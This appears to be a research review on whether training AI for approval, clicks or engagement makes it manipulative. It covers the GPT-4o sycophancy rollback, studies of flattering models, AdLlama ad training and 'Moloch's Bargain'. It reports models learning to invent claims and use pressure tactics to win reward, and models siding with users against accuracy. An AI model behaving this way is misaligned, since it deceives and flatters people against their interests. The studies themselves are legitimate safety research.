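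The most detailed recent experiment rewarded models for changing beliefs instead of winning approval. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai et al., 2026) trained two small Qwen3 models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from London's Old Bailey court. Another model, Qwen3.5, played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The prosecutors were supposed to use only the evidence supplied, which made invented claims easier to detect.

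With a juror who began at a 10% chance of conviction, training increased the average shift towards conviction from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also invented more claims when the researchers had them sell houses and give nutrition advice instead. They had become worse at recognising their own inventions as false, so some may have been errors rather than deliberate lies.

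Some tactics that worked on this juror might not work on a person. The trained prosecutors used lines such as "I urge you to update your belief", which suits a language model that has to report a probability but would sound odd in a courtroom. False information was among the tactics most closely associated with conviction, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment with real people, telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive.

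The attempted remedies had limits like those of the earlier ones. Describing the forbidden tactics to the prosecutor, or first training it on honest examples, helped at the start, but the effect wore off as training for conviction continued. Training it to recognise invented claims made it almost perfect at spotting them, but convictions were still rewarded, and it used about as many improper tactics as before.

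Subtracting reward for each improper tactic worked better. After 200 training steps, the penalty had cut the number of such tactics by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger. Persuasiveness still improved, but only by about a quarter, far less than without the penalty. Starting from honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini gave a better balance. Pressure and threats fell more than false or distorted claims. However, Qwen3.5 played the juror, flagged the tactics to penalise and counted those that remained. Some of the measured drop may therefore reflect tactics it missed, just as the earlier veto model often missed a chatbot steering customers away from a booking.

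## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the study of flattery

In the simulated experiments, researchers decided what users would reward, but in April 2025 OpenAI ran into a similar problem with real users. It released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after adding users' ratings to the training, and withdrew that version within days because it was too sycophantic. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Later experiments found that sycophancy makes people more certain they are right and less willing to make up after a quarrel. These findings give little reason to call sycophancy a superstimulus.

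### What happened in April 2025

OpenAI published the fuller of its two accounts, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

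Offline evaluations, which test a model without real users, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage with other users'. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while but had no pre-release test for it. It decided to follow the users' positive reaction despite the testers' unease.

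OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering users, the withdrawn model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

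### What OpenAI established and what it conjectured

OpenAI knows what it changed, what its tests showed and what its testers said, but it is less sure what caused the sycophancy. On 29 April, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said without qualification that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The May account was more cautious and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account describes a version trained without the thumbs signal, which would show how much that signal mattered.

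The explanation is plausible, because a small change in the balance of rewards can reverse what training favours. Suppose that the reward is a weighted average of a main score and a user-feedback score, with weight w on the feedback. If a flattering reply scores 0.4 lower than a frank one on the main score and 0.6 higher on feedback, its overall advantage is

−0.4(1 − w) + 0.6w = w − 0.4

Training then discourages flattery when w is 0.35 and encourages it when w is 0.45. Any other change that reduced the main score's penalty for flattery would lower the value of w at which training starts to encourage it, so several changes that each seem harmless could together make training encourage flattery, even if none did so alone. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its own.

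In April OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give hands-on testing more weight, and block a launch over a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce small updates. Letting testers' doubts block a launch deals most directly with what went wrong. Early volunteers may simply like a flattering model, as the users in the trial did.

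### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and colleagues studied whether AI models approve of people's actions, rather than whether they agree with factual claims. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), they tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. They counted how often a reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, excluding replies that took no clear position.

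In response to 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time. The researchers report that the models' rate was 48% higher, and their chart suggests they mean percentage points. When given 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The most quoted result comes from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post used, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The Decoder gives the example of someone who hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said the lack of bins was unfortunate.

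The human rate for these posts is 0% only because the researchers selected posts that the forum had condemned. Any disagreement with the forum's verdict therefore counts as sycophancy, even though reasonable people sometimes disagree with it. Cheng and colleagues report that their result also holds when paid raters supply the human judgements, but some of the 51% may still be honest disagreement.

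### What approval does after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes and read an AI reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with an approving or disapproving chatbot. The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on seven-point scales.

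| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Real dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Wish to consult the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

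The effects were smaller but still substantial when the dispute was real, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about it. After the approving chat, participants were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship and 13% more willing to return to the AI. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

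A user trial like OpenAI's would detect the better ratings and users' wish to return, but not that someone had decided against apologizing. That may be why the April update looked good in testing.

The experiments compare approval only with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but dropped them from the final design because readers often took them as approval. The difference between the groups could therefore arise partly because criticism made people reconsider, while flattery left their views unchanged. That would still matter to someone who had asked for advice, but it is a weaker claim than saying that flattery distorts judgement. The researchers also measured intentions straight after one exchange, not whether people later made up with anyone or went back to the chatbot.

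The effect of approval on people's judgement of the dispute did not depend on whether the reply had a warm, informal tone or whether they thought it came from AI or a person. Omissions may matter more than tone or perceived source, since the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

### Training a model to sound warm

In those experiments the verdict stayed the same whatever the tone, but training a model to sound warm can change the verdict. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to sound warmer without changing the facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions of each model questions with known answers.

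The warm models made more errors on every set of questions. The increase was 8.6 percentage points for medicine, 8.4 for common misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 for trivia. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average in this main comparison was 7.4. The researchers then added personal remarks to the questions.

| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models (pp) |
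|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The figures for false beliefs come from a separate analysis that put the gap for plain questions at 6.8 points. Warmth had the largest negative effect when the user was sad or held a false belief, whichever baseline is used.

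Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. Three models trained on cold, terse versions of the same replies had error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than the originals, so retraining alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length still left a gap of 7.0 points. They scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest did worse on knowledge. A developer relying on such tests could miss the problem, as OpenAI did in April.

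The study can't fully separate the effects of warmth and validation. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), includes the instructions GPT-4o was given for rewriting replies. GPT-4o was told to make the messages "extremely warm", as if from the user's closest friend, and to validate the user's feelings. A model trained on such replies may learn to validate beliefs too. Asking models to be warm through the system prompt, without retraining them, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

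### Users who say they are lonely

Sadness also matters for models that nobody has retrained. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 200 posts from the same Reddit forum. Each model first judged the writer's behaviour as an outside observer, then received the post as if from the user. When addressing the user directly, the models dropped between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of their critical judgements. They rarely shifted towards criticism.

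Some of that difference may come from the instructions. The researchers asked for an evaluation only in the observer version, and a model that gives no verdict without an explicit request isn't necessarily flattering the user. This objection doesn't apply to the next step, where Li and colleagues kept the request the same and added a note on how the user had been feeling. The share of criticism that disappeared rose by an average of 12.9 points for lonely users, 10.3 for distressed users and 7.8 for joyful users.

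With 400 posts expressing unpopular opinions, the models seldom switched from disagreeing as observers to fully agreeing when they addressed the user. But where they had agreed only in part, they often moved to full agreement or took no position. They were generally more likely to take no position when the user was upset. When the user was distressed, GPT-4o took no position in 57.9% more of the cases where it had disagreed as an observer, although there were only about 38 such cases. Taking no position can sound tactful while withholding the criticism that the model gave as an observer.

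### Where the bias comes from

The usual explanation for flattery is that human raters prefer agreement and training passes that preference on to the model. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three public datasets of human choices between AI replies. They had a model grade how much each reply validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved validation.

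| Collection | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. The preference was often strongest when the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that raters reward flattery.

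Their results are less reassuring about feedback from a company's own users. Of the three collections, Chatbot Arena is the most similar to OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because its voters judge answers to their own questions. When those voters had made an unjustified moral claim, the more agreeable reply led by 23.4 points, whereas in Community Alignment it trailed by 2.3. Training can also amplify even a weak preference, as the mathematics of reward models shows.

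AI graders are another possible source of flattery. Developers often have one model score another's replies against written criteria, which can accidentally reward agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write criteria for "social harmony", the criteria favoured avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The team chose 20 values likely to cause this problem and trained a small Llama model to pursue or avoid each. Models trained to pursue a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% for models trained to avoid one. Randomly chosen values had no consistent effect.

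Personal information had a larger effect. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models, while a profile of someone else made little difference. The profiles were synthetic, but the result supports OpenAI's suspicion about memory. It also suggests that personalisation, which the company offered as part of the remedy in April 2025, could make the problem worse.

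### Flattery and good manners

Many tests of sycophancy count features of style, such as validating feelings, softening criticism and sounding positive. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues argue in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) that these are also signs of receptiveness, which means showing that you have considered another person's view while still disagreeing with it. Earlier research links receptiveness to better conversations between people who disagree. A test that penalises receptiveness could push developers towards blunter models that users ignore.

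Isley and colleagues had an AI model rewrite Reddit comments that told someone they were in the wrong. The new versions acknowledged the person's view and kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases, yet they scored as markedly more sycophantic. The researchers then showed 200 people pairs of original and rewritten replies. People rated the rewritten human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the person in the wrong would be more likely to listen to them. Those who agreed that the person was in the wrong liked the rewrites just as much. Rewriting replies originally written by AI, which were already fairly receptive, raised ratings by only 0.13 points.

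Part of the large gain may reflect smoother writing, since Reddit comments can be curt. The participants also only predicted who would listen, and nobody tested whether anyone did. Still, the objection is sound for tests that score style. It hardly affects the experiments on quarrels, where approving and disapproving replies gave opposite verdicts, or the warmth study, which counted wrong answers. The objection also weakens the idea that companies must choose between pleasing users and correcting them, because people liked a correction more when it showed some understanding.

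### Newer models

Isley and colleagues measured deference by its effect on the verdict. They gave a model the same dispute twice, once as the user's own story and once as a neutral account of other people, and compared how much blame it assigned. If h is the share of disputes in which the neutral account drew more blame, and l the share in which it drew less, the score is

S = ½ + ½(h − l)

A model whose answers don't depend on who is asking scores 0.5. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, all released in 2026, scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and the older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. Li and colleagues' results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 convert to roughly 0.64 and 0.63 on this scale. Newer models may therefore have improved a good deal, but the two teams also worded their requests differently, which could explain part of the gap.

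The improvement is easy to undo. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56, but the score was 0.48 when the model wrote its answer first and then revised only the manner.

Models differ more when a user makes a doubtful claim. In the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, the rate of inappropriate agreement without a profile ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. Adding the profile raised the rate by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. On average, models gave in more often to users who seemed closed to disagreement (34%) than to those who seemed open to it (14%).

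### Whether flattery is a superstimulus

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them instead of giving better answers. This resembles Tinbergen's red rod, although a response can exploit a quirk without being stronger than the natural one. When Cheng and colleagues attributed the same reply to a person instead of AI, participants trusted it more and were keener to return, by 0.67 points out of seven. Approval from a machine was no stronger than approval from a person, but the models give it more readily than people do.

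Nobody has increased a chatbot's approval in steps to see whether people's response keeps rising, and there are signs that it doesn't. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. Many users found the constant praise irritating, and some tested the chatbot with deliberately bad ideas to catch it flattering them. By contrast, participants in the quarrel experiments often called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair", and those who thought their adviser more objective were also more affected by its approval. Flattery seems to work best when people take it for an independent opinion, so exaggerating it could make it less effective.

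There is a stronger case that flattery works against people's own aims. Someone who asks whether they behaved badly presumably wants to know, and an approving answer can lead them to lose a friendship while making them more likely to ask the same adviser again. "Pleasing error" is too mild a description, because the errors mostly favour the user and training on approval can reinforce them. The evidence fits an oversupply of ordinary approval better than a superstimulus.

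Flattery could affect people differently if they get little approval elsewhere. Noshin and colleagues found that users coping with trauma or isolation often sought out affirmation and valued it, while others compared their attachment to an addiction. By a rough keyword count, concerns about addiction made up about 1.4% of the discussion, but this doesn't show how many people were affected. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that many models become even less likely to criticise users who mention that they are lonely.

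## Advertisements and social media images selected by clicks

A click shows only that something caught a person's attention, while a thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply. Advertisers and the owners of social media pages collect huge numbers of clicks, likes and comments, which they can use to train a system or to decide what to post next. In one test, viewers preferred AI-made advertisements to human-made ones, and Meta has raised click rates by training a model on past clicks. But few of these studies measured emotion, and the clearest sign that competition for attention makes AI writing more inflammatory comes from simulated audiences.

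### AI and human advertisements side by side

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, showed 800 people in the United States two advertisements for an invented phone, one made by people and one by AI. Language models such as GPT-5 wrote the text of the AI advertisements, and the image generator Midjourney made their pictures. Each person saw one of four pairs, and both advertisements in a pair made the same appeal: to expert authority, to popularity with other buyers (consensus), to reasons and product features (cognition), or to limited availability (scarcity). People chose the advertisement they preferred. The researchers then revealed that AI had made one of the two and asked which one.

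| Appeal | Preferred the AI advertisement | Correctly identified it as AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| Consensus | 62.5% | 75.5% |
| Cognition | 59.5% | 64.5% |
| Scarcity | 51.5% | 31.0% |
| All four | 59.1% | 58.4% |

The AI advertisements led by 18.2 percentage points overall, and the lead was statistically significant for every appeal except scarcity. Meguellati and colleagues think that shoppers distrust "act now" messages whoever writes them. But each appeal had only one pair of advertisements, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the appeal from the quality of the two designs. The scarcity pair was also unusual because 69% of viewers mistook the human advertisement for the AI one.

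The team's selection method may have favoured AI, because one of the researchers picked the best of several AI versions for each appeal. Even an amateur's choice among several versions is an advantage, though the team calls its result a conservative estimate because this person had no advertising training. The researchers don't identify who made the human advertisements in this test, so it is unclear whether AI beat strong human work. Viewers who preferred the AI versions often praised their colours and called them "professional" or "inspiring", which suggests they were responding to polish at least as much as to emotional force.

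Of the people who correctly identified the AI advertisement, 50.3% had preferred it, compared with 71.5% of those who mistook it for the human one. Meguellati and colleagues call this 21.2-point difference a detection penalty. They conclude that AI still won after the penalty, because 50.3% is more than the 40.9% who chose the human advertisements overall. But the 40.9% includes people who didn't recognise the AI advertisement. Among those who did, 235 preferred it and 232 preferred the human one, which is effectively a tie.

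Even the penalty for being recognised as AI is uncertain, because people chose an advertisement before guessing which one was made by AI. Some may have assumed that the one they preferred was made by a human. The AI advertisement also did no worse in the pairs where more people recognised it. In the consensus pair, three-quarters of viewers identified it, yet it had one of its largest leads.

The same paper reports an earlier experiment in which 400 people chose one-line advertisements by GPT-3.5 and by human writers almost equally often (51.1% and 48.9% of choices). Some of the advertisements were aimed at people prone to worry and distress. Those people did not rate them significantly higher than other participants did, whether AI or a person had written them, so a message aimed at a vulnerability may not exploit it.

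### Emotional videos with and without disclosure

Unlike a picture of a phone, which viewers can admire without caring who made it, a video of someone grieving invites sympathy for a person who may not exist. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why some AI ads feel creepy while others work*, describes two experiments by Chang-Won Choi and Robert Magee of the University of Mississippi on emotional video advertisements. Telling viewers that AI had made a video could make it seem eerier, which weakened their emotions and made them like the advertisement less.

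In the second experiment, viewers reacted less strongly when the use of AI suited the advertisement's theme, and were more likely to suspect the company of cutting costs when it didn't. Nordqvist gives no effect sizes, so it's unclear whether the penalty is larger than the small one for poems and stories.

AI video can move people even when it isn't labeled as AI-made. *AI video ads prompted emotional reactions in a small laboratory study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment by Mariia Shitova and colleagues, who compared an AI-made advertisement for a fictional career service with a version performed by people. Both versions had the same storyline, music and composition, and the 20 student participants learned about the AI only after watching. They responded emotionally to the AI version, but one pair of videos and 20 viewers are too few to show whether AI-made or human-performed advertisements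 have a stronger emotional effect. Some participants couldn't connect the story with the service in either version, so an advertisement may stir feelings without selling anything.

### How Meta turned clicks into a reward

Laboratory studies ask people what they prefer, while an advertising platform can observe what they do. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025), Meta researchers describe training a model called AdLlama on past clicks. It powers a tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's own text. The training had four steps:

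1. The team collected advertisements for which advertisers had written several texts while keeping the image, title and target audience the same. Each text had at least 2,000 views.
2. It arranged the texts in about 7 million pairs and marked the one with the higher click rate as better.
3. It trained a reward model on these pairs.
4. It trained a small Llama 2 model to write texts that the reward model scored highly.

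The last step used the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and added a penalty for length because the model had tended to write increasingly long text. Thousands of people in effect rated each advertisement by clicking or not clicking on it, without knowing that they were training a model.

The reward model picked the better text in only about 57% of new pairs. Some of its apparent errors must come from noise in the clicks. Suppose two texts have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, and each gets 2,000 views. Chance will reverse their order about 36% of the time, so even a perfect predictor would seem right in only about 64% of such pairs.

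After a certain point in training, this score kept rising but the text became repetitive or irrelevant, which is a familiar problem. Jiang and colleagues therefore checked progress with a second reward model and a small comparison by human raters, and chose a version of the model from before the text got worse.

A ten-week test of AdLlama in early 2024 included 34,849 American advertisers, who created about 640,000 variations of their text. Roughly half the advertisers received AdLlama's suggestions, while the others received suggestions from a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. AdLlama raised the click rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7% (95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 13%). A simpler comparison of total clicks and views showed a larger increase, from 3.04% to 3.44%, so it is clearer that AdLlama increased clicks than by how much.

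The trial doesn't show that AI text beats human text, because both groups had an AI tool. Advertisers could also ignore or edit the tool's suggestions. Advertisers with AdLlama created more variations, 19.9 on average compared with 16.8, but about the same number of advertisements. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best. Part of the gain may come from this selection, because having more variations to choose from could raise clicks even if the average text were no better.

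### Whether clicks reward emotion

Jiang and colleagues did not examine whether AdLlama's text became more emotional, more alarming or less accurate. They used clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. Clicks don't measure whether people were glad they followed the link, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the text worked against anyone's aims.

Older research on human-written headlines suggests what attracts clicks. The news site Upworthy tested rival headlines for the same story on its readers. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, two research teams analysed 105,000 of these headlines, which readers had seen 370 million times between 2012 and 2015. PsyPost's *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption, study suggests* reports that negative headlines drew more clicks across different kinds of news. Sadness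 also increased clicks, but the reported effect was only 0.7%. Emotional headlines gradually became less effective as Upworthy's style lost its novelty.

Reward models for images often give cheerful pictures higher scores, so a system trained on clicks could produce images with a different mood from one trained on ratings. The small effect of sadness also suggests that selecting images by clicks would favour many things besides emotion, such as curiosity or a clear offer.

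*From What Works to Why It Works*, which used 23,437 headlines from such tests, comes closer to showing how training on clicks affects writing. In slides from 2026, Sudhir, a Yale researcher, reports that training a model on the winning headlines led it to write "click-bait style words and phrases". The proposed remedy uses a second AI model to suggest hypotheses about why some headlines won. The researchers keep the set of hypotheses that most improves the writing across the data, then train the first model to favour headlines that fit them.

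This method reduced clickbait, hyperbole and the narrowing of the model's vocabulary, although the researchers had not targeted any of them. Human evaluators preferred its headlines 38% of the time and those from ordinary training 31.5%. Exaggeration seems to have made headlines less appealing here. But the evaluators gave opinions instead of choosing what to read, so the exaggerated headlines might still have won more clicks.

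### Posting many images and repeating what spreads

A page owner needs no reward model to select for attention. They can post many AI images, see which ones spread, and make more like them. Suppose that an owner posts sentimental and other images in proportion to the engagement each kind received in the previous round. If a sentimental image gets g times as much engagement as another image, its odds after t rounds are

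odds after t rounds = starting odds × gᵗ

If sentimental images got 20% more engagement (g = 1.2), their share of posts would grow from 5% to about 25% after ten rounds and 67% after twenty. Repeated selection compounds a small advantage much as training does, even though the image generator never changes. The same process would favor images of cabins or cakes if people clicked on those more.

DiResta and Goldstein (2024), in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, studied 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI images. Many pages copied one another's themes and captions. Posts with nearly identical wording about a first cake received more than a million interactions in about four months. The caption "Made it with my own hands" appeared under pictures of invented people with their woodwork and under a picture of Jesus as a crab,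 which drew 209,000 reactions.

Some pages sent viewers to websites full of advertisements, and others tried to sell products that didn't exist or obtain personal details. Michigan Public (2024) reports that pages sometimes posted dozens of times a day. It also describes a possible cycle in which engagement leads Facebook to recommend a post, which brings more engagement. Recommended posts from sources users had no connection to rose from 8% of views in Facebook's main feed in mid-2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. These figures cover all posts, not only AI images.

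The most widely seen example, an AI picture of a kitchen, was not obviously emotional. It reached 40 million views in the third quarter of 2023, which put it among Facebook's most viewed posts. People may have liked it simply because they would like to own the kitchen. Houses and cabins were the most common theme in the sample, appearing on 43 pages, compared with 28 for children and 13 for Jesus.

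High counts also don't show that AI images outperform photographs. DiResta and Goldstein chose pages that posted AI images, and real pictures with the same captions might have done as well. Fake accounts inflated some audiences. One page, apparently taken from a touring band, went from about 9,400 followers to more than 300,000 within days of changing its name and switching to AI images. A fair comparison would show AI-made and human-made posts to similar users equally often. Feeds of AI video need the same comparison. A company that both made and ranked the clips could repeat the cycle of selection much faster.

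### What people wrote under sentimental images

Miskolczi, in *The illusion of reality*, looked more closely at emotional images. He collected 146 images from 12 Facebook pages, using a checklist of visual errors and a detection program to confirm that AI had made them. He also analysed about 9,000 comments, after removing those that appeared to come from automated accounts. Images of nostalgia and family affection, including elderly couples on their anniversaries and scenes of old village life, made up 49% of the collection. Another 26.5% invited sympathy, for instance for poor or lonely people, and 5% were religious.

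These shares describe only his sample, not Facebook as a whole. He found the pages by searching for words typical of sentimental captions, such as "birthday" and "no one", and then chose pages with varied themes.

Many commenters responded as if the people were real, with congratulations, blessings or memories of their own grandparents. Miskolczi attributes this to mental shortcuts. He argues that viewers scrutinize an image less when it confirms a belief about the good old days, and that a strong first feeling distracts them from flaws such as a misshapen hand. This is plausible, but a comment alone can't show which shortcut, if any, someone used, because people might write the same words under a real photograph.

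He told Dolan (2026), in *The psychology behind the deceptive power of AI-generated images on Facebook*, that even crude images drew strong reactions if the story was moving. This suggests that people reacted largely to the subject and caption, rather than to a visual feature that only AI can exaggerate. He also thinks that many people commented to feel less alone or to get a reply, and that AI makes an existing kind of manipulation faster and cheaper to produce.

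The evidence is less clear on whether pity works as well as warmth. Dolan reports high engagement with images of a child whose birthday everyone has ignored. *Collective blindness as a side effect of good intentions*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that images of neglected children drew less engagement and more scepticism. PsyPost's *Cognitive biases and emotional triggers make AI-generated images highly deceptive* reports that images of apparent neglect generally drew strong emotion, but some images of neglected birthdays drew a cooler response. Only about 1% of Miskolczi's sample, or one or two images, showed children with ignored birthdays, so his data can't settle the question.

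### Training models to win over simulated audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competing for an audience makes AI writing more harmful. The title refers to a race in which each competitor gains by giving up something that everyone values. El and Zou used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, for three tasks: selling products, writing campaign speeches for real candidates, and turning news articles into social media posts. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the facts supplied.

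For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people, who each read both messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message most of them chose. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of each message. GPT-4o checked the model's messages for problems before and after training.

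The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem for the text-feedback version.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitch | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist language in a speech | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Added figures in a speech | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Added figures in a social media post | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
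| Encouragement of unsafe acts in a post | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The largest increase in the paper's abstract, 188.6% more disinformation on social media, comes from Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The trained Qwen won 57.5% of comparisons with the untrained version, where 50% would be a tie. Llama also improved at the task, but its disinformation fell. For sales and elections, the abstract combines figures from different training runs. The 6.3-point gain in sales and the 14% rise in misleading pitches came from different training methods, and the gain in votes was Llama's, while the increase in harmful content was Qwen's.

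"Disinformation" also meant only that GPT-4o had found numbers that were not in the source material. This measure would count a true figure from elsewhere but miss an invented story without numbers. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80.

The measure of populism is more relevant to emotional intensity, because it flagged charged phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the country. Populist language rose by 6% to 25% of its starting level with both audiences, both models and both training methods. Misleading sales pitches also became more common in every case, though some increases were within the variation between repeated checks. But with the second audience, added figures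 in speeches did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

Deception can't explain most of the gains in win rate. The share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose by only 0.3 percentage points, while its win rate rose by 5.9. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, 5.6 points would remain unexplained. Qwen's pitches were misleading more often after training, yet they hardly sold better. The false claims may therefore be a by-product of a more vivid style, as they seemed to be when chatbots learned to produce more facts.

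El and Zou tested one result on real people. For 49 products, 38 participants chose between descriptions written by Llama before and after training, and they preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). The analysis treated every choice as independent, although about 19 people judged each pair. Under the same correction as for the Barcelona soundtracks, a correlation of about 0.15 between judgements of the same pair would make the result statistically insignificant.

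That test covered only sales, and it didn't measure whether misleading descriptions attracted more buyers. Nobody showed the speeches or social media posts to real voters or users. The simulated audience included fictional characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and GPT-4o-mini may favour kinds of writing that people don't. El and Zou point out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims. They may not do so often, though, since participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations rarely noticed false claims.

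## Companion chatbots built to keep people talking

Just as the owner of a Facebook page can see which pictures spread, the maker of a companion app can see which replies keep a person talking and which bring them back the next day. Apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a chatbot that plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character, but people also confide in ordinary assistants. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, mostly general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

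Mishra argues in *Irresistible by Design* that companion chatbots built to keep people talking are superstimuli for human social instincts. A chatbot answers at any hour, takes up whatever the user says, rarely disagrees and adapts to the user as the conversation goes on, whereas a friend gets tired, has troubles of their own and sometimes takes the other side.

Mishra's essay reports no measurements, and these features don't all support the argument equally well. Constant availability may lead people to use a chatbot more, but it doesn't make each exchange more appealing. Agreement is also weak support, because participants in the experiments on quarrels responded no more strongly to approval from a machine than to approval from a person. Attention and personal adaptation are better candidates, because a chatbot could offer more of either than any friend does.

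### Sympathy from AI and from people

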